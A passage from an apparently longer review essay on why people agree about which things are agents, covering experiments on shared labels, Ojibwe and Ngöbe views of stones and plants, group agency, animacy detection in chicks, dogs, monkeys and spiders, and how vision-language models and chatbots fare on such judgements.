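They recruited 1,480 people online, all living in the United States with English as their first language, and randomly assigned them to 80 pairs and 60 larger groups (15 each of 6, 8, 24 and 50 people). The groups had no contact with one another. They were shown a series of 1,500 abstract shapes, each blending smoothly into the next, so there were no natural dividing lines.

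In each round, two members of a group saw the same three shapes. One of them knew which shape was the target and typed a label of up to six characters. If the other picked the right shape, both earned 10 cents; otherwise, both lost 1 cent. Everyone played at least 100 rounds and never saw the same shape twice, so a label was worth reusing only if it covered a range of shapes.

The players came up with nearly 5,000 labels. Guilbeault and colleagues compared the vocabularies of two groups with the Jaccard index:

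J = (labels both groups use) / (labels at least one group uses)

The index averaged 6% for pairs, 35% for groups of 24 and 50% for groups of 50. (Two vocabularies of equal size with an index of 50% share two thirds of their labels.) The largest groups also divided the series of shapes at similar points, unlike the pairs. Giving pairs more rounds only entrenched the differences between them.

The proposed explanation starts from the fact that a few labels, such as "crab" and "bunny", occurred to many players independently, while most occurred to hardly anyone. A label tends to spread through a group once enough members use it. Guilbeault and colleagues count it as having reached this point when at least a quarter of the members have thought of it themselves. If each of n members thinks of a label with probability q, the chance of this is

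P = Σ C(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from n/4 upwards

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. The table gives the result for two invented labels.

| Group size | Members needed | Label that occurs to 40% of people | Label that occurs to 5% of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 64% | 10% |
| 8 | 2 | 89% | 6% |
| 24 | 6 | 96% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 13 | 99% | under 0.0001% |

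If there were 100 of the rarer labels, about ten would pass the threshold in any given pair, and a different ten in the next pair. In a group of 50, practically none would. Large groups therefore resemble each other for the same reason that large samples do. (In this experiment, as in evolution, separate lineages kept arriving at the crab.)

Groups might also have settled on "crab" because it suits the shapes best. To test this, the researchers ran six more groups of 24, in which they had 37% of the members use "sumo" for the shapes that other groups called "crab". In all six groups the other players adopted the planted labels, and the average overlap between vocabularies rose from 35% to 58%. A group can evidently settle on a label that few of its members would have thought of, if enough people use it.

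"Crab" was common from the start because the players had similar eyes, had all seen crabs or pictures of them, and spoke the same language. Talking to each other amplified what they already had in common. The Annenberg School for Communication's press release, *Why Independent Cultures Think Alike When It Comes to Categories*, therefore goes too far when it adds in its title that the cause is "not in the brain". Players from another culture might have begun with different favourites, and their large groups might then have converged on something else.

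The experiment did not test judgements about agents, so applying it to them is an extrapolation. If most people in every community are inclined to see a dog as an agent, conversation within each community could bring nearly everyone to that view, even if the communities never had contact with each other. Where opinion starts out divided, as it may over thermostats, a determined minority could decide which view prevails, and different communities might reach different conclusions.

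### Agents nobody has seen

Hardly anyone claims to have observed some widely accepted agents, so people must rely largely on each other's word about them. In 2006, the psychologist Paul Harris and colleagues asked young children whether various things exist. The children were confident about germs, somewhat less confident about Santa Claus and the Tooth Fairy, and sure that there are no flying pigs. Harris has suggested that children notice how adults talk. Adults tell children to wash their hands without saying that they believe in germs.

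Children rely on evidence as well as testimony. In a study published in 2004, Jacqueline Woolley and colleagues told preschool children about the Candy Witch, a being new to them who swaps sweets for a toy at Halloween. Some of the parents then made the swap during the night. Among the older children, those whose parents made the swap believed in the witch more strongly than those whose parents did not, and belief was still high a year later. The toy was evidence, but it would have meant little to a child who had never heard of the witch.

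These children learned that a particular agent exists, but not what an agent is, because a child must already understand wanting to understand that the witch wants sweets. They also did not learn to see something familiar as an agent.

Testimony can also influence what a person treats as an agent. In *Ojibwa Ontology, Behavior, and World View* (1960), the anthropologist Irving Hallowell describes Birchstick, an Ojibwe hunter he worked with in Canada. Birchstick shot at a bear, missed, and had to hold it off with the butt of his gun. He remembered his father telling him that a bear always understands what you say to it, so he told the bear to go away if it wanted to live, and it left.

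Birchstick thought this fitted what his father had said. A hunter with a different father might have thought that the bear had lost interest, as charging bears often do. If a bear that understands nothing is nearly as likely to leave as one that understands, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the episode should barely change anyone's mind. Both hunters would regard the bear as an agent but differ over how much it understands.

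### Holding people to their reasons

The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki point out that people also work at making themselves easier to interpret. McGeer argues that when people describe each other in terms of beliefs and desires, they regulate behaviour as well as predict it. Suppose Anna tells her friends that she wants to give up smoking. They now expect her to refuse cigarettes, and if she takes one they will ask her why. She can put it out, say it is her last, or admit that she has changed her mind. Each response brings her behaviour and her stated desires closer together, and after years of such conversations most people do much of this unprompted.

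Two chess players can interpret each other's moves because both have learned the rules and are trying to win. Someone who moved the pieces to make attractive patterns would confuse opponents, who would soon stop playing with that person.

In his 2013 book *Mindshaping*, Zawidzki starts from a problem much like Armstrong and Mindermann's. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may think it is dry outside, or he may know that it is raining and enjoy getting wet. Zawidzki argues that imitation, teaching and pressure to follow norms have already made people alike, so the obvious guess about a neighbour is usually right. That would help explain how people come to share the assumptions about reasonable wants that Armstrong and Mindermann say people must have.

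Experiments on copying give this view some support. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box, using some steps that were useless. When the box was transparent, so that anyone could see these steps did nothing, the chimpanzees mostly skipped them but the children mostly copied them. An observer who knew the local way of opening the box would therefore understand the children better than one who expected every agent to take the most efficient route.

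Mutual shaping can cover firms as well as people. A firm can publish a policy, sign a contract and answer a complaint, and customers and courts can hold it to what it has said. Nobody can do this with a spider, which builds its web the same way whatever people expect of it and can't give reasons for what it does. A dog falls in between, because its owner can train it to wait at the kerb but can't ask it to justify itself when it doesn't.

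Most people presumably still regard spiders as agents, so their agreement about animals must come from something other than mutual shaping. Infants also treat a moving box as having a goal long before anyone asks them for their reasons. Mutual shaping could explain why people are so good at working out what other people want, and perhaps why this gets harder abroad. The similar scores of Shuar and German viewers count slightly against that last suggestion, although chasing and fighting probably depend less on local norms than promising or insulting does.

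### Stones in the Ojibwe language

Communities differ in what they say about stones, plants and thunder. When two people disagree about whether something is an agent, they may be using the word differently, relying on different evidence, or working with different concepts. One way to find out is to ask what each expects the thing to do. If they expect the same behaviour, and the disagreement ends once each has explained what they mean, they differed only over the word. If they expect different behaviour, they have probably seen or heard different evidence, or they trust different people. If they expect the same behaviour and understand each other, but still disagree about which features matter, they have different concepts.

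The Ojibwe language sorts nouns into two classes, which European scholars named "animate" and "inanimate". The animate class includes people and animals, but also the sun, thunder, stones, kettles, pipes and some trees. This does not necessarily mean that Ojibwe speakers think kettles are alive. Hallowell reports that the speakers could not state the distinction themselves, and he compares it to grammatical gender, which can look just as arbitrary. For example, the French word for "table" is feminine, but French speakers do not think that tables are female.

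He asked an old man whether all the stones around them were alive. The man thought for a long time and answered, "No! But some are."

He explained the second part by saying that, during a ceremony his father was leading, he and others had seen a big round stone roll around the tent after his father. Hallowell also heard about a boulder with markings like eyes and a mouth. When a ceremonial leader tapped it with a new knife, the mouth opened, and he took out a small bag of medicine. In another story, a trader dug up a boulder in his potato patch and sent for a leader named John Duck. John Duck bent down, quietly asked the boulder whether it had ever been in his pavilion, and said that it answered no.

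Hallowell concludes that the Ojibwe, like outsiders, do not see stones in general as animate, but allow that certain stones might be, and rely on experience and testimony to settle it. On this reading, the two groups would agree about almost every stone. They differ about a few because they have heard different reports and began with different priors. Hallowell writes that outsiders shut a door which the Ojibwe leave open. If shutting it means assigning zero probability to any stone being alive, no amount of evidence could change the outsiders' minds, and the condition for merging of opinions fails.

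Even the rolling stone is a doubtful example of an agent. Hallowell says that people took its movement as proof of the leader's power rather than the stone's own choice. They attributed the movement to an outside cause, much as viewers of a swerving dot do when a wall is nearby.

Harvey (2017), in *If Not all Stones Are Alive…*, thinks that scholars have still not fully understood the old man's answer. Harvey holds that a being becomes a person by acting towards others as a person should, whatever kind of thing it is. If the old man meant this, he and Hallowell had different concepts of a person. The old man's four words are probably too few to show which reading is right. Hallowell's evidence also comes from conversations with only a few people, so it can't show how far the Ojibwe agreed among themselves.

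This kind of thinking also occurs outside small hunting societies. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, shamans in Swedish cities treat everything as a living person filled with spirit, while the Yukaghir of Siberia do not count their stones, skis or food as persons.

### Plants in Panama and Illinois

*Grounding principles for inferring agency* (ojalehto, Medin and García, 2017) compared the Ngöbe, an Indigenous people of Panama, with students at a university near Chicago. In the first experiment, the researchers interviewed 11 people from each group. The Ngöbe participants came from a community that farms, fishes and dives on a forested island. Everyone ranked 16 pictured things by their capacity for thought, communication, morality, hunger or desire, and could leave out anything they thought lacked the capacity altogether. The table shows how often they included each kind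 of thing.

| Kind | Ngöbe adults | US students |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93% | 85% |
| Animals | 100% | 83% |
| Plants | 55% | 21% |
| Sun, clouds, rain, ocean and rocks | 45% | 8% |
| Robot and computer | 38% | 29% |

The difference between the groups for the robot and the computer could easily be chance, so the Ngöbe participants did not just attribute more to everything. The students also ranked these machines higher than the Ngöbe did.

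As with the survey of 13 characters, these averages don't show how much people within each group agreed. Each person also ranked only about three of the five capacities.

Participants' explanations help show the reasons for their rankings. Asked whether dogs communicate, many Ngöbe counted barking as communication, while the students often wanted to know whether the dog meant to convey anything. The Ngöbe referred to needs, purposes and directed change about 4.3 times per hundred words, compared with 0.9 for the students. The students mentioned consciousness more often, at 1.3 times per hundred words compared with 0.2 for the Ngöbe.

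A second experiment, with 24 Ngöbe adults and 35 students, varied the wording. Some participants judged whether a thing can feel hunger, and others whether it can feel hunger for food or nutrients. The longer wording, which relates the thing to its surroundings, led the Ngöbe, but not the students, to attribute more capacities. ojalehto and colleagues take these results as evidence of two concepts of agency. In one, an agent is something that interacts with its surroundings in a directed way, and in the other it is something with a mind.

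Other researchers, including the anthropologists Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer, think that everyone has the same concept of a mind and that some cultures stretch it to cover plants. Knowing what each group expects plants to do would help decide between these views. In a further pair of experiments, which also form part of ojalehto's dissertation *Who's at Stake?* (2017), 23 Ngöbe adults and 34 US students predicted how plants would behave and judged their capacities. In the version published in *Cognition*, both groups expected plants to act towards goals, but the Ngöbe were more likely to credit them with capacities such as wanting. Because the two groups made similar predictions, a difference in evidence can't fully explain why they described plants differently on these questions.

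The Ngöbe were more likely than the students to expect plants to communicate or to help their relatives. Some botanists have recently reported such behaviour, although others dispute how to interpret it. People who grow their own food have watched far more plants than most students have, and ojalehto suggests that this expertise, rather than a different concept, may explain their answers. Language could also matter, since a word for wanting in Spanish or Ngöbere may not mean quite what it does in English. To explore this, the study had some students answer in Spanish, while the Ngöbe participants answered in either Spanish or Ngöbere.

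This bears less clearly on why people agree about which things are agents. ojalehto and colleagues say they are asking what capacities people infer once they have detected an agent, not whether people detect agents differently. A Ngöbe farmer and a student in Illinois might both see a vine reaching for a post as pursuing a goal, but disagree about whether it thinks.

### Thunder, spirits and gods

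Hallowell and his hosts heard the same thunder, but his hosts attributed it to Thunder Birds, which they thought of as persons who hunt, marry and talk. They had some evidence for this. Thunder in their region came and went over the same months as the migratory birds, with an average of one day of thunder in April, five in July and one in October. One man had also seen a strange bird lying on the rocks during a storm when he was about twelve. His elders doubted him at first, because hardly anyone sees a Thunder Bird, but they accepted his story when a man who had dreamed of one confirmed the description.

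So the elders disagreed with Hallowell about whether a dream can confirm a sighting, but they were not credulous. He tried to explain thunder as a natural phenomenon and did not change their beliefs, though he admits that his explanations were feeble. Most people who believe that thunder comes from electrical discharges also believe it because someone told them.

Sharing a language did not guarantee agreement either. During another storm, an old man asked his wife whether she had heard what was said, and she replied that she hadn't caught it. A younger Ojibwe man sitting with them, who had adopted many outside ways, did not realise at first that they were talking about the thunder.

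The case of the sun is closer to that of the two observers on the grid, who forecast the same moves but explained them differently. Hallowell infers that his hosts expected the sun to rise the way one expects a neighbour to get up in the morning. They would have made nearly the same forecasts as an astronomer, but they allowed for exceptions, as in a story about two old men who competed to send the sun up and down.

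People who disagree about God usually disagree about whether he exists, not about whether he would be an agent. A believer and an atheist can agree that God, if he exists, has purposes and knows what people do. Upbringing clearly affects whether people think he exists. In a study published in 2014, Kathleen Corriveau, Eva Chen and Paul Harris told five- and six-year-olds stories that included biblical miracles. Children who went to church or to a religious school mostly said that the main characters were real people, and children who did neither mostly said that they were made up. A survey that asked only "Is God an agent?" would mix up the two questions, since an atheist might say no only because she thinks God doesn't exist.

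### Are firms agents?

The John Templeton Foundation, describing one of its research grants, contrasts contemporary Western society, which ascribes agency to groups of people, with societies that may extend it to non-humans. But Western philosophers disagree about whether groups are agents. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organised groups really are, and that a group can hold a view that most of its members reject.

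Suppose a board of three directors will open a factory only if there is enough demand and the firm can hire enough workers.

| | Enough demand? | Enough workers? | Open the factory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views contradict each other even though each director's views are consistent. The board could avoid this by voting only on demand and workers and deriving its decision from those two votes. It would then open the factory, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. An observer who treated the board as a single agent reasoning from its stated views would predict this decision correctly, while one who knew only what each director thought about opening would get it wrong.

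By contrast, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig argues that claims about what a group did are really claims about what its members did together. He can account for the factory by describing the directors, their votes and the rule they follow. That description is longer, but it includes everything an observer could learn from the board's behaviour.

The two sides could watch the same board for years without settling this, because neither expects it to do anything the other rules out. They disagree about whether consistent goals and judgements are enough to make something an agent, or whether it also needs a mind of its own. They seem to have different concepts of an agent, though some of the dispute may be about the word. An observer who calls something an agent whenever its goals help to predict it should accept that a firm is one. Someone who thinks agents must be able to feel will refuse, and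 ojalehto and colleagues mention that Western respondents tend to see corporations as able to think but not to have experiences.

List and Pettit argue that holding a group responsible can give its members a reason to set up procedures that make it fit to be held responsible. If so, whether a group is an agent may change with how people treat it. For example, a loose crowd of traders may start to behave like a firm if people keep suing them as one.

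### One slime mould, four sciences

Scientists in different fields can read each other's papers, but their training teaches them different labels. Hallgren's draft paper *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (2026) compares how six fields model agents and attributes the differences to what each field is trying to predict. One example is the slime mould *Physarum*, a single cell with no nervous system. When placed in a maze with food, it spreads along every passage, then withdraws from the dead ends and keeps a tube along the shortest route between the food sources.

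Hallgren describes control theorists as seeing a set of feedback loops:

dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σ (ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the amount of living material in one segment of tube and ρᵢ* is its target level. The first term pulls the segment towards its target, as a thermostat does with a room, and the second evens out differences with the neighbouring segments j. The constants α and β set the strength of each effect. This counts as a minimal sort of agency. (As it stands, the equation settles into a pattern fixed by the targets, and nothing in it favours a shorter route, so it can't be the full explanation of the maze.)

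In Hallgren's account, developmental biologists see clear goal-directed behaviour, produced by many parts of the cell that each respond to local conditions. Computer scientists see a process that finds good routes without any true agent. Cognitive scientists would probably deny that the cell is an agent, because it has no working memory and no mental representation of its goal.

A table in the paper lists the features that models need in each field. All six fields require goals and limits on computation. Four require memory, three require strategic reasoning, and only cognitive science requires the ability to represent other minds. Hallgren calls the table illustrative. It summarises published work, not a poll of scientists, so it does not show how many cognitive scientists would refuse to call a slime mould an agent.

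Much of this may not be disagreement. If memory is necessary only for predicting what cognitive scientists study, a control theorist can leave it out without contradicting anyone. But Hallgren also says that the fields would make different predictions, and evidence can settle some of those. On the cognitive scientists' view as Hallgren presents it, a slime mould should not learn from experience. In 2016, Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour reported that slime moulds that repeatedly had to cross a bridge coated with quinine or caffeine, which are bitter but harmless, gradually stopped hesitating. That is a reason to reconsider for anyone who denied that slime moulds are agents because they can't learn, but not for someone who thinks an agent must represent its goals, since a cell can get used to a bitter taste without representing anything.

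## How to tell the explanations apart

People have similar brains, watch similar animals and talk to one another, so any of the four explanations could account for their agreement that dogs are agents and stones are not. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need cases where some of these similarities are absent. They can test observers from another species, show people different behaviour, compare communities, or ask people about an unfamiliar kind of system. The table lists the results we should expect if each explanation were the only correct one.

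| Explanation | Observer of another species | Different evidence | Different community | Different kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Agrees with us if it can learn from the same behaviour | Verdicts depend on what each observer has seen | Little effect if people have seen similar behaviour | People agree once they have seen enough of it |
| Shared evolved cognition | Agrees less, the more distant its relation to us | Verdicts depend on whether the right cues appear | Little effect | People agree less about things that lack the cues |
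| Structure in the world | Agrees if it needs to predict the same things and has similar limits | Verdicts change when goals stop helping to predict | Little effect | People agree where goals help a great deal or not at all |
| Social learning | Disagrees unless people have taught it | What others say matters more than behaviour | Large effect | Verdicts follow local talk |

The rows for shared evidence and structure in the world are similar because behaviour can hardly be evidence of a goal unless the goal helps to predict it. They differ for observers like Dennett's Martians, who have all the evidence but can predict behaviour without attributing goals.

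### Ten witnesses or one

All four explanations are consistent with people agreeing that dogs are agents and stones are not, so finding more of this agreement hardly helps us choose between them. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems that attributing goals to dogs helps predict what they do.

Suppose ten people glimpse something in the undergrowth and all call it an agent. They are right if describing it as an agent would help to predict it. Each person says "agent" with probability 0.8 if that description would help and 0.2 if it wouldn't, so each verdict has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the ten people make their mistakes independently, the ratio for all ten verdicts is 4¹⁰, or about a million. But if they all rely on the same inherited detector, which is right or wrong for everyone at once, the ratio is only 4, however many people agree.

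Real observers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose each person follows the shared detector with probability c and otherwise makes an independent judgement. For ten verdicts of "agent", the likelihood ratio is then:

L = [0.8(c + 0.8(1 − c))¹⁰ + 0.2(0.8(1 − c))¹⁰] / [0.2(c + 0.2(1 − c))¹⁰ + 0.8(0.2(1 − c))¹⁰]

| Chance of following the shared detector (c) | Likelihood ratio for ten verdicts |
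|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 |
| 0.1 | about 189,000 |
| 0.5 | about 230 |
| 0.9 | about 7.5 |
| 1 | 4 |

The same calculation applies if everyone learned the label from one teacher. A shared detector can mislead almost everyone who has it. When Heider and Simmel showed their film to 34 women, 33 saw the pieces of cardboard as living beings. Better evidence would come from observers whose mistakes have a different source.

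### Chicks on their first day

Newly hatched chicks have had no chance to learn from people or each other, and researchers can hatch them in darkness and control the first thing they see. Lemaire and Vallortigara (2022), in *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)*, explain that chicks hatch ready to explore and soon form an attachment to something that should be their mother, so they need some way of picking out living things.

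Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, showed chicks points of light that moved like the joints of a walking animal. The chicks preferred to approach these displays, whether the lights moved like a hen or like a cat, a potential predator.

*Spontaneous preference for visual cues of animacy in naïve domestic chicks* (Rosa Salva, Lorenzi and Vallortigara, 2016) compared chicks with people more directly. People rated a moving red blob as more like a living creature when it accelerated. Chicks preferred a blob that suddenly sped up and slowed down again to one that moved at a constant speed. The preference disappeared when the researchers hid the moments at which the speed changed. Two later studies replicated the basic preference, and human newborns show a similar one.

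But chicks do not respond to every cue that matters to people. Six-month-old infants expect a new creature to keep the same end in front when it moves. In *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation*, Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues (2023) tested 200 chicks for a preference for this consistency and did not find one. The males showed no preference, while 62 of the 94 females first approached the shape that kept swapping its front and back, which the researchers hadn't predicted.

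The preferences chicks do have are also fairly weak. In the same group's earlier experiments on how a shape turns, the effects averaged about 0.28 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, roughly six chicks in ten favour the more lifelike shape, so two chicks picked at random would often disagree.

Still, these results are hard to explain by social learning or shared evidence, because the chicks had no earlier experience of moving things. At least one species inherits a bias towards some of the motions that make things look alive to people.

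### Dogs at a chase

Adult dogs have seen plenty of movement, so they provide less evidence about what is innate, but they show how another species responds to a chase. Abdai, Baño Terencio and Miklósi (2017), in *Novel approach to study the perception of animacy in dogs*, used real moving objects instead of a screen. Dogs took more interest in objects that had moved as if one were chasing the other than in objects that had moved independently. Abdai (2025), in *Perception of animate motion in dogs*, adds that the dogs approached the objects from the chase sooner and were quicker to touch and grab a ball attached to them.

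On a screen, dogs soon looked away from the chasing shapes and towards the ones moving independently, as human adults and five-month-old infants do. A common explanation is that observers recognise the chase quickly and then turn to the movement they haven't worked out. This is plausible, but it lets researchers count a preference in either direction as a sign of recognition. The results show that dogs can tell the displays apart, but it is less clear how dogs interpret them. Abdai acknowledges that dogs might be reacting to something else, such as how predictable the motion is.

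If the dogs' response came from an inherited hunting instinct, dogs bred to chase might respond differently from dogs bred to retrieve. Abdai and a colleague compared the two groups and found no overall difference in which display they preferred. Cats also distinguished chasing from independent motion, but reacted differently from dogs.

### Macaques and the triangles

Monkeys are much closer relatives of ours than dogs or chicks are, yet they are the clearest case of an animal that doesn't respond as people do. Schafroth, Basile and colleagues (2021), in *No evidence that monkeys attribute mental states to animated shapes*, tested six rhesus macaques. The films were 12 of the later ones with two triangles, though the paper calls them Heider–Simmel animations. In four, the triangles drifted at random. In four others, they had simple goals, such as chasing. In the last four, one triangle seemed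 to respond to the other's state of mind, for example by coaxing it out of hiding.

People rest their gaze on each point longest when watching the films about states of mind and shortest when watching the random ones. The macaques' gaze rested longer in the films about simple goals than in those about states of mind, but this difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the amount of motion on the screen. Across the 12 films, how long the macaques' gaze rested correlated at −0.17 with how long people's did, and at 0.24 with how intentional people had rated each film.

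The macaques did not agree with each other either. Only one of the 15 pairs of monkeys showed a significant correlation in how long they looked at each film, about as many as we would expect by chance.

This is fairly weak evidence that macaques can't see goals in shapes. With only 12 films, a correlation of 0.24 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.7. The monkeys also watched the films only 30% of the time, compared with 60–80% for videos of other monkeys, food or predators. Schafroth and colleagues point out that macaques may never mock or seduce anyone the way humans do, so films about monkey behaviour might produce a different result.

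They also describe a more informative comparison from studies of marmosets. Marmosets looked longer when another marmoset, or a robot resembling one, abandoned its goal, but not when a black box did the same. Human infants attribute a goal to a box at five months. If both findings hold up, marmosets agree with us that other marmosets have goals, but are less ready to attribute goals to boxes. That would fit an inherited difference in how widely each species attributes goals, though the human infants may also have seen more boxes.

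Great apes may be more like us. Researchers have reported that chimpanzees and bonobos attribute mental states to shapes, but the shapes in the bonobo study had eyes, and the chimpanzees may have understood only how the objects were related.

### Jumping spiders on a ball

Jumping spiders are a better choice of independent observer because they are so distantly related to us. In *Perception of biological motion by jumping spiders*, De Agrò, Rößler and colleagues (2021) suspended 60 of them, one at a time, above a lightweight ball floating on air. When a spider tried to turn, it rotated the ball instead, showing which way it wanted to face. Two clouds of dots crossed a screen in front of it. In one comparison, the dots in one cloud moved like the joints of a walking spider, while those in the other moved at the same speeds in random directions.

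The spiders turned towards the random dots. They showed no preference between the walking spider and a scrambled version, in which each dot kept its path but started from a different place. De Agrò and colleagues had expected the spiders to turn towards the more lifelike display. The researchers suggested afterwards that the spiders' side eyes had already recognised the living motion, so the spiders turned their sharper front eyes on the display they couldn't identify.

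A later experiment, described in *Seeing life in the teeming world* (De Agrò, Galpayage Dona and Vallortigara, 2024), gave this explanation some support. Researchers painted over all but one pair of each spider's eyes. Spiders that could use only the front pair of side eyes turned towards the lifelike dots, but those that could use only side eyes further back turned equally often towards both. The front pair of side eyes therefore seems to connect to something that detects living motion, while the others seem to respond to any motion.

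Some spiders also use motion to plan an attack. One species, *Yllenus arenarius*, used its special method for hunting caterpillars on a projected grey rectangle that crawled. Attacking spiders nearly always struck a black spot at the leading end of a moving rectangle, but struck either end at random when the spot was at the trailing end. They apparently expect a head to come first. Many arthropods also play dead, which would be of little use if their enemies did not rely on signs of life.

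### Alive, or trying to get somewhere?

Most of these experiments show that an animal can detect living motion, which isn't the same as attributing a goal. For Abdai, something looks animate if it has lifelike features, such as starting to move by itself, and is an agent if it has some control over what it does, for example by moving towards a goal. In their 2024 review, De Agrò and colleagues similarly argue that the brain's "life detectors" need no understanding of what being alive involves.

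Even human infants need more than self-started motion to attribute a goal to an object, so a chick that prefers a self-starting blob may not be attributing a goal to it.

Chasing comes closer to agency because the chaser's movement is directed at a goal, as *Selection for specific behavioural traits does not influence preference of chasing motion* points out. But an animal could detect a chase just from how closely the two paths depend on each other. To show that it attributes a goal to the chaser, researchers would need something like the infant experiments with barriers, in which the sensible path changes while the goal stays the same. Abdai lists as an open question whether dogs that see something as animate then expect goal-directed behaviour from it. Lemaire and Vallortigara say it is still unknown whether any animal detects chasing innately.

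The evidence from animals supports wide agreement about what moves like a living thing. Agreement about which things have goals might be just as wide, but few experiments have tested this.

### Inherited once or evolved twice

Similar detectors in two species may come from a common ancestor or may have evolved separately. In *Sensitivity to the role of an animated agent from observed interactions*, De Roni, Geraci and colleagues (2023) say that birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago. Lemaire and Vallortigara think that chicks and people probably inherited their shared biases from a common vertebrate ancestor. If so, their detectors are partly the same, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent detectors. If each detector were right 80% of the time, agreement between two independent detectors would have a likelihood ratio of 16, while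 agreement between two copies of the same detector would have a ratio of 4.

Even a shared inheritance is some evidence that the detector is useful. Mutations tend to damage structures that an animal no longer needs, as happened to the eyes of fish that moved into dark caves. A detector that has survived in both lineages for 300 million years has probably helped both to find companions, prey or predators, unless it is a by-product of something else they needed.

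The spiders may have evolved their detector separately from vertebrates. De Agrò and colleagues (2021) consider this more likely because sharp eyesight is widely thought to have evolved independently in vertebrates and arthropods, but they leave the question open. If they are right, the spiders are about as close as biology comes to Wentworth's crabs, since separate lineages would have arrived at similar ways of sorting what they see. That would be good evidence that there is something in the world worth detecting. Jointed animals do all move in a recognisable way, because the distance between neighbouring joints, such as the elbow and wrist, stays the same as they move.

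### Machines that have read about triangles

Today's vision-language models, which take in images and text, are a poor independent check on human judgements of agency. They share no evolved ancestor with us, but much of what they learn from was written by people. A model that calls one triangle in Heider and Simmel's film a bully may be repeating one of the film's many published descriptions.

The models agree with people less than one might expect. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to describe 12 of the triangle animations. Other language models scored the descriptions from 0 to 5 for how much intention they attributed to the triangles. For animations about states of mind, the nine models averaged 2.31, compared with 4.3 for typical adults and 2.9 for autistic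 adults in earlier research. They averaged 1.97 for animations about simple goals and 0.92 for random motion.

The scale runs from 0, for an action that wasn't deliberate, to 5, for an action meant to affect another's mental state. A model could therefore treat the triangles as agents throughout and still get a middling score, so these scores don't show that the models failed to see agents. The scoring models also knew which kind of film each description was about, which may have helped to separate the three averages.

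The test also put the models at a disadvantage. People watched about 20 seconds of film, while each model saw 16 still frames in a grid. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the films for four of the models, the average score barely changed, so the order of events seems to have had little effect on those models. By contrast, people who watched Heider and Simmel's film in reverse told much more varied stories than those who watched it forwards. Five of the nine models ranked the three kinds of film in the expected order when the researchers numbered the frames, but none did without the numbers. Newer models, or models that can watch the film itself, may do better.

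Another experiment, reported in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025), tested models on the choice infants face when someone swaps two toys. Given two pictures to choose between, 75 of 100 adults correctly predicted what the actor would do next. Four of the models tested got 37, 41, 53 and 63 right out of 100, where guessing would give about 50.

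Because the models were trained on so much human writing, their disagreement with people is more informative than their agreement. It suggests that learning how people talk about agents is not enough to make an observer see agents where people do. This counts slightly against social learning as the whole explanation, but the models might just be bad at detecting motion.

A program that had not learned from human descriptions did much better. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) made animations of two shapes moving around barriers, pushing objects, and helping or obstructing each other. They asked 200 people to choose each shape's goal from a list, with 20 people judging each of 100 animations. The average answers of two halves of the viewers correlated at 0.92. If each half has ten people, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a correlation of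 about 0.53 between two individuals, so viewers agreed well but far from perfectly.

The researchers' program, SIMPLE, extends Baker and colleagues' idea of planning in reverse. It guesses the shapes' goals, relationship and strengths, simulates how they would then move, and compares the simulated path ŝ with the observed path s. A guess h gets the likelihood

P(s | h) = exp(−β Σ ‖sₜ − ŝₜ‖)

where β sets how severely the program penalises a mismatch. The program then revises its guesses, concentrating on the moments where the simulation went most wrong. Its goal judgements correlated with people's at 0.82. The other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all scored below 0.6.

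This shows that an observer with no childhood, community or language can reach the same verdicts as people. But SIMPLE's priors still came from people, because Ying and colleagues gave it a list of possible goals and built in the assumption that shapes plan. The program also couldn't conclude that a shape had no goal at all.

### Chatbots

People deciding whether a chatbot is an agent have to choose between judging by its behaviour and judging by how it works, because chatbots converse like people but work quite differently. They don't have to make that choice with most animals.

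The same conflict appeared in the 1960s, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that mostly turned a user's sentences back into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Knowing how the program worked evidently did not stop her from treating the conversation as private.

Modern chatbots are much more convincing. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a program, then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a particular character, people chose it as the human 73% of the time. So after a short conversation, people may be unable to tell a chatbot from a person, whom they certainly regard as an agent. Anyone who accepts this but still denies that the chatbot is an agent must be relying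 on something else, such as longer experience with it or knowledge of how it was made.

Surveys show that people disagree about chatbots, but the best-known questions are about consciousness. In the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, published in 2025 with data from 2023, about one in five US adults said that some AI systems were already sentient. In a study published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that about two thirds of 300 US participants attributed at least some capacity for experience to ChatGPT. People who used it more tended to attribute more experience to it, though this doesn't show whether use changes people's views or the reverse. The wording probably explains much of the gap between the two results, since allowing for some capacity is easier than declaring a system sentient. Neither figure measures how many people think that ChatGPT pursues goals.

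A 2024 study by Fabian Anicker and Golo Flaßhoff comes closer. *Agents without Agency*, by Timaite and Castelle, reports that after talking to a chatbot, some people in the study regarded it as an agent in a questionnaire and others did not. Timaite and Castelle note that people can disagree like this even when they share a language and culture. A simple version of social learning makes that hard to explain, although a community may need time to settle on a label for something new.

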